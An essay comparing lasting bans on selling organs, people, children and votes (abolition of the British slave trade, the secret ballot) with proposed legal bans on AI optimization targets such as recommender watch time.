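# Bans on selling votes, organs, children and people: why they lasted, and whether bans on AI optimization could

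## What these bans forbid and what it means for one to last

Most countries forbid the sale of human beings, children, votes and transplant organs, and many discourage payment for blood, though they let people buy and sell almost everything else. *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025) describes philosophers who defend such limits as wanting to restrict trade in particular goods while leaving markets in general alone. Several of these bans have lasted despite strong and steady demand, and some critics of the technology industry cite them as models for what the law could do about AI.

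The ban on selling kidneys is the most puzzling case. A healthy person can live with one kidney, and American law lets people give the other to a relative or a stranger. But the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of organ purchases* (2023) makes it a crime to acquire or transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", which the Congressional Research Service's *Living Organ Donation and Valuable Consideration* defines as money or its equivalent. The buyer and seller each face a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Donors may still recover their travel and housing costs and lost wages. Patients die waiting for kidneys, and some of them would pay for one, so the law prevents a deal that both sides may want, even though the donor could legally give the same kidney away.

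### Four terms for a sale that people object to

Commodification means treating something as a thing that people may buy and sell. In *Market-Inalienability*, the legal scholar Margaret Radin (1987) uses the word narrowly for actual buying and selling, and broadly for pricing a thing or weighing it by monetary costs and benefits even when nobody sells it. Human eggs were commodified in the narrow sense in Massachusetts and California when the economist Alvin Roth (2007) wrote *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*. Both states let women sell eggs for fertilization but only donate them for research. Radin's example of the broad sense comes from Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, who described the prevention of rape as a way to secure property rights in women's persons. Radin thinks this analysis badly distorts what it describes, even though nobody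 in it sells anything.

Roth calls a deal a "repugnant transaction" when the parties want it and other people think the law should not allow it, even though those other people are not obviously harmed. His clearest example is dwarf tossing, in which a large person pays to throw a small one, often in a bar. A French performer who made his living by being thrown sued to overturn local bans and won at first, but in 1995 the Council of State upheld the bans on grounds of human dignity. He then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that dignity consists in having a job, and the committee sided with France.

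In *Money and commodities*, an excerpt from his *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer asks what money can buy before he asks who has how much of it. He calls a trade a "blocked exchange" when a society bans it because money should not buy that good. The examples in *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of the chapter, include human beings, votes, officials' decisions and exemption from jury duty.

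Market-inalienable, another of Radin's terms, describes a thing that its holder may give away but not sell. A kidney is market-inalienable in the United States. An exemption from jury duty is not, because it can't be given away either, though its sale is a blocked exchange. Repugnance describes how bystanders feel about a deal, and a repugnant deal can be legal, as dwarf tossing still was in many places when Roth wrote.

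### Banning a price and banning the thing itself

Unlike the ban on selling kidneys, the ban on selling slaves rests on a wider prohibition, that of slavery itself. The 1926 *Slavery Convention* defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers of ownership. The definition does not mention a price, so it applies equally to an owner who bought a slave and one who received a slave as a gift.

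In *Markets without Limits* (2016), the philosophers Brennan and Jaworski hold that if it is inherently wrong to have a thing, it is normally wrong to buy or sell it. They call this the Principle of Wrongful Possession, and their plainest example is child pornography. They think the principle covers nearly every sound objection to a sale, apart from special circumstances such as a promise not to sell. They argue that people may do for money whatever they may do for free, so they reject the usual case against selling kidneys and votes. They are unsure whether anyone may volunteer for slavery, but they hold that if it is wrong, it is wrong even without payment.

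Their challenge shows why a ban on a price is unusual. Its defenders have to explain why paying for a permitted act makes it forbidden, a problem that opponents of slavery don't have. Enforcement also differs, since a lawful and an unlawful kidney transplant can look identical in the operating room.

A birth mother may place her child for adoption, just as a person may donate a kidney, but Roth notes that the Hague Convention on Intercountry Adoption and an American statute of 2000 forbid paying her for the child. Votes are a mixed case. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, points out that the objection to transferring a vote applies even when no money changes hands. Votes therefore fit a category described by Krawiec (2009), a law professor: things so closely tied to a person's rights and responsibilities as a member of the community that the state will not let anyone separate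 them. But people may lawfully vote the way a friend asks them to, as long as they aren't paid for it. Under the U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), anyone who pays or takes payment for voting or not voting faces up to a year in prison, or two if the violation was willful.

Some bans on paying for something are also indirect attempts to stop the thing itself. In 1998, Californians voted 60 to 40 to outlaw the sale of horsemeat for human consumption. Roth observes that supporters disliked people eating horses, and that restaurants are easier to regulate than home kitchens.

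### Three ways for a ban to last

A durable ban can mean one that stays law, one that people mostly obey, or one whose scope does not shrink. A ban can be durable in one of these senses but not another.

Drug prohibition shows that a law can last without being widely obeyed. *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, an account of Roth's later book *Moral Economics* from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, reports his comparison of drug dealing with murder for hire. Both carry severe penalties. Hired killers commit almost none of the roughly 20,000 murders a year in the United States, while Roth attributes more than 100,000 deaths a year to opioid overdoses and notes that over 40 percent of federal prisoners are serving drug sentences. His explanation is that nobody wants to be murdered, whereas drug users want the drug and will look for a seller. The comparison is rough, because overdose deaths depend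 on how harmful the drugs are as well as how many are sold, but it is enough to show that many people break drug laws.

It is harder to judge whether a ban has kept its scope. Congress passed the organ law in 1984 and in 1988 extended its definition of an organ to fetal organs. In 2007 it added an exception for paired donation but left the ban on cash sales unchanged. In paired donation, two patients, each with a willing but biologically incompatible donor, swap donors. Agmon counts barter as a form of buying and selling, and by that definition the exception narrowed the ban. But the Justice Department concluded in *Legality of Alternative Organ Donation Practices Under 42 U.S.C. § 274e* that such swaps do not violate the prohibition even without an exception, which would make the exception a clarification.

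A ban's scope can also grow. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 outlawed slavery and involuntary servitude in the United States, except as punishment for crime. Courts have since read it to cover indentured servitude, under which many Europeans worked for years in exchange for passage to America.

### Optimization and proxies

Optimization is the search for the option that scores highest on a chosen measure. Many AI systems learn this way. During training, a program makes choices, receives a numerical reward for each one, and adjusts itself so that choices with high rewards become more likely. The developers decide what the reward measures. They can seldom directly measure what they care about, such as whether a viewer is satisfied, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as time spent watching.

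Suppose a service has three videos to offer one viewer, who later rates each of them from one to five stars.

| Video | Minutes watched | Stars given later | Minutes that count if only four- and five-star videos count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Match highlights | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Prank with a long-delayed ending | 35 | 2 | 0 |

A system rewarded for minutes watched learns to show the prank because 35 is the largest number in that column, not because anyone told it to waste the viewer's evening. It would pick the cooking lesson if the reward were stars, and the highlights if the reward were the last column, even though the viewer's tastes haven't changed.

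YouTube has repeatedly changed what its recommendations optimize for. It says its discovery features once aimed at views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks even if people soon stopped watching. YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell 20 percent. It later decided that "not all watchtime is equal" and began asking viewers for star ratings, counting only time spent on videos they gave four or five stars as "valued watchtime." Since most people don't fill in a survey for every video, the company trained a model to predict their answers. It now uses predicted ratings where actual ones are missing, and even the actual ratings are only a proxy for satisfaction. A YouTube director told the trade publication PPC Land that "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value." These are the company's descriptions of its own product. They are good evidence that the people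 running a large optimizer know its proxies miss something, but weaker evidence that the later proxies fixed it.

Companies keep optimizing for a proxy partly because it makes money. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a mathematical study of users and algorithms, calls engagement a common proxy and notes that video recommenders optimize for prolonged viewing to raise advertising revenue. Its model also covers a chatbot that optimizes for human approval. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) combined surveys of young American adults with exercises in which they arranged their own feeds. Ranking by what people said they valued looked like a promising complement to ranking by engagement. The participants' comments suggested that engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms. Users cannot observe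 a company's motives, but their guess is consistent with how platforms earn money from advertising.

### What a ban on AI optimization would be

A ban on AI optimization forbids either training, tuning or using an AI system to maximize a given target, or using AI in a given domain at all. A rule against training recommenders to maximize minutes watched would ban a target. Like the kidney law, it would leave the activity, in this case recommending, legal but forbid one way of doing it. The campaign against lethal autonomous weapons seeks to ban the use of AI in a domain.

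Such a rule is hard to draft. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) discussed the European Union's ban on certain manipulative AI systems, which was then a proposal and is now part of its AI Act, and warned that it would be very hard to determine whether a given system counts as manipulative. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that nearly anything might persuade somebody, so a ban on persuasive AI would have to cover a large share of AI or leave many loopholes. Both objections concern rules that name an effect on people. A rule that names a training target gives an inspector something more definite to look for, though a developer could switch to a closely related target, such as return visits.

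Shoshana Zuboff, the scholar known for the term "surveillance capitalism", brought the older bans into the argument. In 2019 Fortune reported her view that online advertising is a market in "human futures", meaning predictions of what people will do, and that lawmakers should outlaw such markets "the same way we've outlawed trade in human organs or babies or slaves." An op-ed carried by Reset Tech, *It's not that we've failed to rein in Facebook and Google*, also cites slavery and organs in arguing for a ban.

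Zuboff was attacking a trade, so a banned trade is a fairly direct precedent for her. It is a less direct precedent for a ban on optimization, since a company can train a system to maximize viewing minutes without selling the viewer anything. But prices and optimizers are both powerful general methods. A price puts a good on the same scale as everything else money buys, and an optimizer will raise whatever number its developers can define. In both cases, objectors believe the method damages certain goods and want the law to keep it away from them. Radin's broad sense of commodification comes closest to covering both, because there she objects to measuring personal things on a single scale, whether or not anyone sells them.

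### Justification and survival

Whether a ban is justified is a separate question from why it lasts. Sandel (2013), a political philosopher, addresses only the first when he notes that people can buy kidneys on the black market and asks whether the law should allow it. Proof that every sale in a market is bad would not settle whether to ban it, because one would still have to compare life with the market against the best available alternative without it. Radin concedes this, since she thinks an ideal society would keep markets away from everything important to personhood, but that in an unequal society it may sometimes be better to allow partial sale.

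The causes that keep a ban in place may not be good reasons for it. Roth quotes a 1998 article in which Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues argued that the familiar objections to kidney sales are so weak that they look like attempts to justify the repugnance that really drives the prohibition. If they are right, the ban could last indefinitely without being justified. Cserne, a legal theorist, finds that scholars work around such feelings, try to make sense of them or explain them away, and only the attempt to make sense of them offers the ban any support.

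Roth doubts that anyone can reliably predict what people will find repugnant. He compares dwarf tossing with wife carrying, a race in which large men carry small women over an obstacle course. Wife carrying has a world championship in Finland, and the traditional prize is the woman's weight in beer. It is hard to find a principle of human dignity that condemns dwarf tossing but allows wife carrying.

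## People: the end of the slave trade and of legal slavery

Modern law bans the sale of people because it bans owning them, but Britain banned the slave trade before it banned slavery. In 1807 Parliament forbade British subjects to trade in slaves and closed the West Indian colonies to slave imports. Owners there kept the people they already held and could still sell them to a neighbor. Parliament did not vote to free them until 1833.

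The trade was flourishing when abolitionists set out to end it. Royal Museums Greenwich counts about 1,340 slaving voyages from British ports between 1791 and 1800, which carried nearly 400,000 Africans to the Americas. Abolitionists attacked the trade first because they expected slavery to collapse without it. It didn't. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that planters treated slaves no better once imports had stopped. *Capital and Coercion* (Martins, 2026) finds that households in the Cape Colony kept accumulating slaves for decades. The end of imports had driven up slave prices, and Martins thinks owners wanted slaves more as a financial asset than as labor.

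### Emancipation and the payment to owners

A second campaign, against slavery itself, began in 1823. Enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled in 1831. Planter-led militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Baptist and Methodist churches, which disgusted much of the British public. In May 1833 abolitionists gave Parliament petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that August.

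The act provided £20 million for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), an economics blog post, puts the sum at about 5 percent of GDP, or roughly £25 for each of more than 800,000 enslaved people. The government borrowed the money and made the last payments on the debt in 2015. The post defends the deal as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. Most abolitionists at the time opposed it because they believed nobody could rightfully own a person. Kaufmann and Pape think compensation passed because upper-class members of Parliament did not want to set a precedent against private property. That seems right, since the slave owners had no more than about 19 firm supporters in the Commons by then. They could not have blocked emancipation alone, but other property owners might have helped them.

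The act also turned slaves into "apprentices" for five to seven years. The Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) describes this as compulsory labor backed by physical punishment. Leaders of both parties refused to reopen terms they regarded as a compact with the planters. Campaigners replied that the country had paid its £20 million and slavery continued. After another round of petitions, the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

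### Patrols, treaties and courts

Britain's ban applied only to British subjects, and slave traders could evade it by sailing under another flag. From 1811 to 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic a decade. British courts had approved the seizure of foreign slave ships during the Napoleonic Wars, but in peacetime no navy could lawfully stop another country's merchant ships unless it suspected piracy.

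Britain therefore had to get other governments' permission. According to an essay in Boston Review, it used threats, cash and moral persuasion to get treaties from Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands in 1817. Each side could search the other's ships, and captured slave ships went before a "mixed court" with one judge from each country. If the judges disagreed, a lottery picked an arbitrator from one of the two countries to cast the deciding vote. If the court ruled against a ship, it freed the captives and had the ship auctioned. These courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people, though some of them ended up in apprenticeships in Cuba and Brazil that were virtually slavery. In the peak years, as many as one slave ship in five or six ended up in court. Others escaped by flying the American or French flag, or because the early treaties did not cover a ship that was plainly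 equipped to carry slaves but had none on board.

In 1845, as a treaty with Brazil was running out, Parliament authorized the navy to search Brazilian ships. Five years later British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships. Brazil then passed its own law against the trade and enforced it, and by 1853 imports had fallen almost to zero. The United States agreed to mutual searches in 1862, and Cuba, the last large market, banned imports in 1867.

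Historians disagree about how much the navy contributed. Lester, a historian critical of patriotic accounts of the patrols, cites David Eltis's conclusion that they did little before 1850 and worked afterward only because Brazil and Cuba withdrew from the trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80 percent of the trade's elimination, but that figure includes the coercion that made Brazil and Cuba withdraw. Both accounts imply that closing the markets where people bought slaves mattered more than catching ships. A naval captain had similarly told a parliamentary committee that slaves would be as easy to get as "hogsheads of sugar" as long as there was demand and money, according to *The Slave Trade Resolution*, Hansard's record of an 1858 debate.

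### The end of legal ownership

American slave owners were far richer and more powerful than British ones. Abolition also required a constitutional amendment, which the slave states could block because three quarters of the states had to approve it. The states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment in December 1865, only after the Confederacy lost the Civil War. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment barred federal and state governments from compensating former owners.

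Brazil freed its remaining slaves in 1888, also without paying the owners. Broadstreet's *Investigating the Political Economy of Slavery Abolition in Brazil* attributes abolition to a new alignment among planters, whose interests had long divided them, and to the actions of enslaved people. *British Entanglement with Brazilian Slavery* (2026) describes how British individuals and firms continued to own people and invest in slavery in Brazil for half a century after Britain's own Abolition Act.

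The end of the Atlantic trade did not end slavery within West Africa either. Odijie (2025) describes a colonial ordinance that maintained local slavery in the Niger Delta, and the African campaigners who opposed it through letters, newspapers and contacts abroad. The 1926 Slavery Convention, which defines slavery by the powers of ownership, committed its parties to abolish it "progressively and as soon as possible" but set no date. A supplementary convention in 1956 added debt bondage, serfdom, the sale of women into marriage and the handing over of children for exploitation. Mauritania was the last country to abolish slavery by law, in 1981.

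### Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

If slavery was already dying, we can learn little from its abolition about whether a ban can survive when people want to break it. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it was dying, and pointed to exhausted soil, indebted planters and a glut of sugar. In his account, British manufacturers had once profited from the West Indian colonies but had come to want free trade and cheaper sugar from elsewhere. He thought abolition therefore suited them, and that economic change had made it easier for the humanitarians to win.

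Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 with a book called *Econocide*, his word for the killing of a healthy business. The trade figures support his view. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in the five years to 1807. Investors in slaving voyages normally earned slightly under 10 percent, according to *Beyond and against capitalism* (Stamatov 2014).

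Williams's case looks stronger for 1833 than for 1807, because by then the West Indian economy was shrinking. But the ban on the trade had helped cause that decline. In the 35 years after 1807, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

Later scholars looked for a less direct link between capitalism and abolition. David Brion Davis thought that condemning slavery helped British industrialists present wage labor as legitimate. Thomas Haskell thought that long-distance commerce taught people to trace the remote effects of their actions, including those on slaves. Stamatov objects that Davis's argument should also apply to industrialists in France and Catalonia, who sided with slavery. His objection to Haskell is stronger. Slave traders ran some of the most complex long-distance businesses of their day, yet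 none joined the abolitionists.

Accounts of abolition now also give enslaved people a larger role. A draft paper by Leon-Ablan (2024), *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, finds that members of Parliament with more constituents who owned slaves in colonies that had revolts were more likely to vote for abolition, although they might have been expected to defend those constituents' property.

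Most historians now reject the claim that slavery was in economic decline before 1807, but they have not agreed on another explanation for abolition. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), one historian still points to economic factors and another to the revolts. Christopher Brown, a historian interviewed by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, does not think abolition was inevitable. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that Britain outlawed a profitable business and kept the ban while its rivals took over that business.

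### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape tried to measure this sacrifice. They looked for cases in which a country pursued a moral aim abroad at a real cost to its own citizens, and they judged Britain's campaign of 1807–67 the most expensive in modern history. About 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly of disease. The economic losses, as yearly averages for 1808–67, were these:

| Source of loss | Percent of national income |
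|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Payment to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trading and sales of supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

The entries add up to 1.95 percent, although the total printed in the article is 1.78. For comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in development aid without commercial conditions.

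Only the first three lines, 0.22 percent together, are money that the government spent or failed to collect. The rest is income that Britons would have earned, or money they would have saved on sugar, if the trade and slavery had continued. Lester complains that campaigners for a naval memorial have quoted the total as the cost of the West Africa Squadron, the ships that patrolled for slavers. The squadron's costs all fall within the first line. He is right, but forgone profit is still the right measure of how much temptation a ban can withstand. It is also harder to estimate than a naval budget, because it depends on a guess about sixty years of trade that never took place.

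Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 and acknowledged that they expected to lose exports to Africa. The £20 million in compensation for slave owners was projected to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years.

### Why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape found that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery violated a basic right to liberty, yet no significant group demanded action until the early 1780s. Many scholars explain moral campaigns of this kind by the spread of universal beliefs about human dignity, often through activists who work across borders, but in Britain such beliefs were common long before they had any effect.

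The people who finally brought about abolition were mainly Dissenters, Protestants such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers who were outside the Church of England or drifting away from it. They believed that God punished nations for their sins, and many Britons took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of his anger. Dissenters also saw slavery as akin to the aristocratic government and established church that restricted their own rights. They accepted heavy losses because they thought England's moral survival was at stake. Foreign allies helped them little. After the French Revolution frightened British conservatives, the Dissenters' early links with French abolitionists hurt their cause for more than ten years.

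Dissenters were too few to pass laws alone, and the abolitionists had no votes to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else. Politicians supported them anyway, because association with a popular moral cause made an unpopular government look more legitimate. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll," in contrast to an ordinary logroll, in which two factions trade votes on each other's favorite issues. In 1807, banning the slave trade was also an easier concession than letting more people vote, since most of the cost fell overseas.

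The Dissenters gained more direct power in 1832, when the Reform Act gave many of them the vote. They made up about 21 percent of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857 the two main parties finished between 4 and 16 points apart, so either could lose power by offending the Dissenters. The Whig government fell in 1841 after it tried to lower the duty on foreign sugar, most of it grown by slaves.

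This account may give the Dissenters too much credit. Petitions against the trade in 1791–92 carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost 20 percent of adult men, while the three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807. Moral opposition had spread well beyond them, although signing a petition required no sacrifice. Kaufmann and Pape also acknowledge that they built their theory from this one case, so it cannot be used to test the theory.

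Public commitment to ending slavery also had limits. In 1846 Parliament equalized the sugar duties after all. Demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record of the 1780s. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (2025) treats this as a tragic case of a tariff reform that harmed people outside the market it was meant to help. Evans (2026), in *Slavery's Long Goodbye*, disputes that Britons were ever uniformly or persistently against slavery.

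Even so, they kept paying for the patrols, which used more than 14 percent of the navy's fleet at their peak around 1850. *The Long Campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, studies the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols. According to Marginal Revolution, it finds that members supported the patrols mainly out of principled opposition to the slave trade. This is compatible with the coalition theory, because members could vote from conviction while governments kept the issue on the agenda for fear of losing Dissenters' votes.

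However, the best-known of these votes is hard to interpret. In March 1850 William Hutt proposed giving up the treaties that prevented Britain from recalling the squadron. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, made it a vote of confidence, as The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained, and told about 160 Liberal members that he would resign if the motion passed. The motion failed, but members could have voted against it just to save the government. Members could also oppose the patrols without supporting slavery. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, argued in the debate that the patrols had failed and had even delayed more humane policies in Brazil, according to Dickens Journals Online. The squadron also shrank when the navy needed ships elsewhere. Eltis, whom Lester quotes, notes a sharp drop in 1840, as Britain assembled its first naval expedition of the Opium War, and another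 weakening during the Crimean War of 1854–56. But Britain kept ships on the coast for as long as the trade lasted. In 1869, with the trade from the west coast over, the navy was cutting the station to 11 ships from a former 28, as Hansard records.

### Why consent does not lift the ban

The philosophers Brennan and Jaworski, who reject most bans on sales, were unsure whether anyone may volunteer for slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that no one may, because society respects people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices. But Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free society would let adults sell themselves.

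The main question about slavery contracts is whether a past choice may bind people who have since changed their minds. A willing servant can keep serving without a contract, so it matters only once he wants to leave and the owner needs the police to bring him back. If the state refuses to enforce the contract, people can still serve a master for life, as long as they keep choosing to.

Consent can also reflect how bad the alternatives are. An 1856 Virginia law let free Black people choose a master and become slaves. Other laws required many freed people to leave the state, and some of those who asked to be enslaved did so to stay with their families.

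American law applies the same reasoning to debt. Peonage means forcing a debtor to work for a creditor, and an 1867 statute abolished it whether the service was "voluntary or involuntary." A debtor may still work off what he owes, but if he quits, the creditor can only sue him for the money. Alabama tried to get around this by treating quitting without repaying an advance as evidence of fraud. Alonzo Bailey took a $15 advance on a year of farm work and left after little more than a month, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court struck down Alabama's rule in 1911 because it used the threat of criminal punishment to make people work for their creditors. The main exception is military service, where a volunteer who signs up for several years and then walks away can go to prison.

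Indentured labor lasted longer because workers agreed to it at the start. After abolition, the British government helped move more than one million indentured workers from India, according to the University of Reading's *BBC Interview with Neha Hui*. They typically signed up for five years, and those who left early could be fined or jailed. India stopped the recruitment in 1917, more than eighty years after the Abolition Act. It did not outlaw bonded labor at home, in which families work off debts, until the 1970s. Under the 1956 convention, a pledge of labor is debt bondage, even if the debtor agreed to it, when the fair value of the work is not deducted from the debt or when the length and nature of the work have no defined limit.

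### Forced labor and the prison exception

No country's law now treats a person as property, so the ban has lasted well as law, but people still break it. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021. It defines forced labor as work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not offered to do voluntarily. States imposed 3.9 million of these cases, and private employers and other individuals imposed the rest, including 6.3 million cases of forced commercial sex. The agency's estimate of 49.6 million people in "modern slavery" also includes 22 million in forced marriages.

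Most of the victims in these numbers are not slaves in the nineteenth-century sense. Nobody holds legal title to them, so nobody can mortgage them, leave them in a will or have a court return them after an escape. The ban ended the legal market in people but not the demand for workers who cannot leave, and employers now hold such workers through withheld wages, debts, confiscated passports and violence. Some of that control is close enough to ownership to meet the 1926 definition.

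The 1930 convention behind the agency's definition exempts work required by a court conviction, as long as a public authority supervises it and does not hire the prisoner out to private parties. The Thirteenth Amendment's exception for punishment has neither condition. After the Civil War, Southern states leased convicts, most of them Black, to mines, railroads and plantations. Alabama was the last to stop, in 1928.

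Several states have since narrowed the exception in their own constitutions. Colorado voters removed it in 2018, as did voters in Nebraska and Utah in 2020 and in Alabama, Oregon, Tennessee and Vermont in 2022. Louisiana voters rejected a confusingly worded amendment in 2022, after its sponsor had turned against it. In November 2024 Nevada voted to remove the exception, while about 53 percent of Californians voted to keep theirs. These amendments may have little effect inside prisons. In 2022 prisoners in Colorado sued the state, alleging that it still punished people who refused to work.

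## Votes: how the secret ballot made buying them a bad deal

The secret ballot made bribing voters a bad deal because candidates could no longer see how each man voted. Courts had never enforced these bargains, but candidates hadn't needed them to when they could see each vote and pay only the men who voted as agreed. A slavery contract loses its value to a master in much the same way if the police won't bring back a servant who walks out.

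Laws against bribery had achieved much less. In Britain, an act of 1729 set a fine of £500 for bribing a voter, but candidates were still bribing voters on a large scale in the 1860s. According to ECPPEC, a research project on eighteenth-century English elections, candidates got around the early laws by overpaying voters for travel, buying goods from them at inflated prices, or giving money to voters' wives and children.

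### Voting in public

Before the secret ballot, British voters announced their choice to officials, often in front of the town hall, while a clerk wrote it down beside their name, occupation and address (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq, *An Introduction to Special Issue*, 2016). At Beverley in 1868, where the novelist Anthony Trollope stood as a Liberal and lost, the Conservative agent kept a list of voters and what he had paid each one, according to Papers on Parliament (2001). Trollope still opposed the secret ballot because he thought it unmanly. John Stuart Mill also opposed it, because he regarded voting as a duty to the public that people should perform in public view.

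Elections in the Australian colony of Victoria often took place in pubs. The historian John Hirst describes in *Making Voting Secret* how each candidate had a room stocked with food, drink and voting papers that his committee had already filled in. The clerk posted the running count every hour. When the count was close in the late afternoon, voters who didn't care who won gave their votes to whichever candidate offered the most drink.

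American parties printed their own ballots, in colors that their agents could recognize. In 1859, voters got these ballots from party workers or cut them out of a newspaper, then pushed through a crowd to hand them in (Lepore, *How we used to vote*). An agent could follow a man he had bribed and watch him hand in his ballot. According to the University of Idaho, many ballot boxes in the 1880s were glass, and the parties competed for "floaters," who sold their votes to the highest bidder. *From Open to Secret Ballot* (Aidt and Jensen, 2015) cites an 1892 estimate that 16 percent of Connecticut's voters were willing to sell their votes, for $2 to $20 each.

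Such figures may be too high, because many come from reformers. The University of Virginia's *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* criticizes scholars for using anecdotes about corruption to explain away the period's high turnout.

### A ballot that leaves no proof

Voters in Victoria wrote their candidate's name and their own on any piece of paper. Leaving their own names off would have hidden their votes, but it would also have let anyone slip extra papers into the box. Henry Chapman, a lawyer who had recently moved to the colony, solved this in 1856 by proposing that the government print the ballots.

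An official gave each voter one signed ballot that listed all the candidates. The voter took it into a private stall, crossed out the names he didn't want, folded it so that the signature still showed, and dropped it into the box in front of the returning officer. The ballots all looked alike, so party agents could no longer recognize their own, and the stall kept them from seeing the voter's marks. The voter could not take the ballot away, so he had nothing to show a buyer.

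Teorell and colleagues quote the political scientist Stein Rokkan, who pointed out that secrecy has two parts. Voters must be able to hide their choice, which protects a tenant from his landlord. They must also be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to, because a man selling his vote would gladly show the buyer his ballot.

Victoria's ballot was not completely secret. Officials wrote the voter's number on the back so that investigators could trace fraudulent votes, and the House of Lords insisted on the same safeguard when Britain adopted the system in the Ballot Act of 1872. Massachusetts adopted the system, which Americans called the Australian ballot, in 1888. Nine more states followed in 1889, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Vote That Failed*, and South Carolina was the last, in 1950.

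Suppose one more vote is worth $20 to a candidate, and a voter who prefers his opponent wants at least $5 to switch. If the candidate can see the ballot, he pays only for votes he gets, so the two can agree on any price between $5 and $20.

Now suppose the buyer can't see how people vote, and only one in ten of the people he pays votes as promised. He has to pay ten people to gain one vote, so he can offer each of them at most $2. That is less than the $5 an honest seller wants, so the honest sellers drop out. This leaves people who plan to cheat and people who would have voted for him anyway. He gains nothing by paying either group, so he should stop buying votes.

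Hirst finds that most voters in Victoria seem to have kept their promises to candidates after the secret ballot began in 1856, and that they still expected a drink in return. William Nicholson, who moved the resolution for the secret ballot in Victoria's legislature, had expected candidates to stop buying food and drink for people whose votes they couldn't check. The attorney general, William Stawell, had thought electors would drink a candidate's grog and then vote against him.

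### Was the trade already dying?

Vote buying, like slavery, might have been in decline before anyone abolished it. Aidt and Jensen argue that rising incomes had begun to undermine it. In their model, a voter's price is

p = Δ / λ

where Δ is how much worse off he would be under the other party's policies and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to him. A dollar matters less to richer people, so they charge more. As prices rise, the parties that depend on bribery buy fewer votes and have less reason to block the secret ballot.

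Aidt and Jensen tested this on fourteen countries between 1820 and 1913. A country that was average on everything they measured had a 0.3 percent chance of adopting the secret ballot in a given year. With income per person one standard deviation higher, the chance was 2.6 percent. Among American states, the same comparison using income per worker showed a smaller increase, from 0.21 to 0.37 percent. Extending the vote to more people made little difference in either group.

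That links income to the timing of the reform, but it doesn't show that vote buying had declined first. Aidt and Jensen looked for evidence in turnout. If bribes were drawing people to the polls, turnout should have fallen less after the reform in places where vote buying had already declined. In American elections for governor from 1870 to 1950, it fell less in richer, more urban and better-educated states. They estimate that the secret ballot cut turnout by about 12 percentage points in states averaging three years of schooling, by 7 points at four years, and not at all at a little over five.

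Their British test is weaker. It compares 65 constituencies in the elections of 1868 and 1874, before and after the Ballot Act, and measures modernization by the number of people per house. Crowded houses could just as well be a sign of poverty, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Bribe prices are better evidence. Christopher Kam collected data from more than 500 British elections for *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections*. According to Teorell and colleagues, he found that the secret ballot halved the price of a bribe. Rising incomes should have pushed the price up, since richer voters charge more. The fall makes sense if buyers could no longer check how the people they bribed had voted.

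Other reforms probably helped reduce vote buying too. An unpublished conference paper, *The Market for Votes in Victorian Britain* (2008), also used bribe prices and concluded that earlier changes in the rules for challenging elections were the critical factor. Candidates in Kam's data shifted more of their spending to food and drink and to getting supporters to the polls. Parliament capped campaign spending in 1883, which limited how much of this they could do.

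Chile's experience suggests that secrecy itself mattered. Landowners there could count on their workers' votes until the country adopted the Australian ballot in 1958. Baland and Robinson, cited by Teorell and colleagues, found that right-wing parties then lost support and land prices fell. Buyers had been paying partly for the votes that came with an estate.

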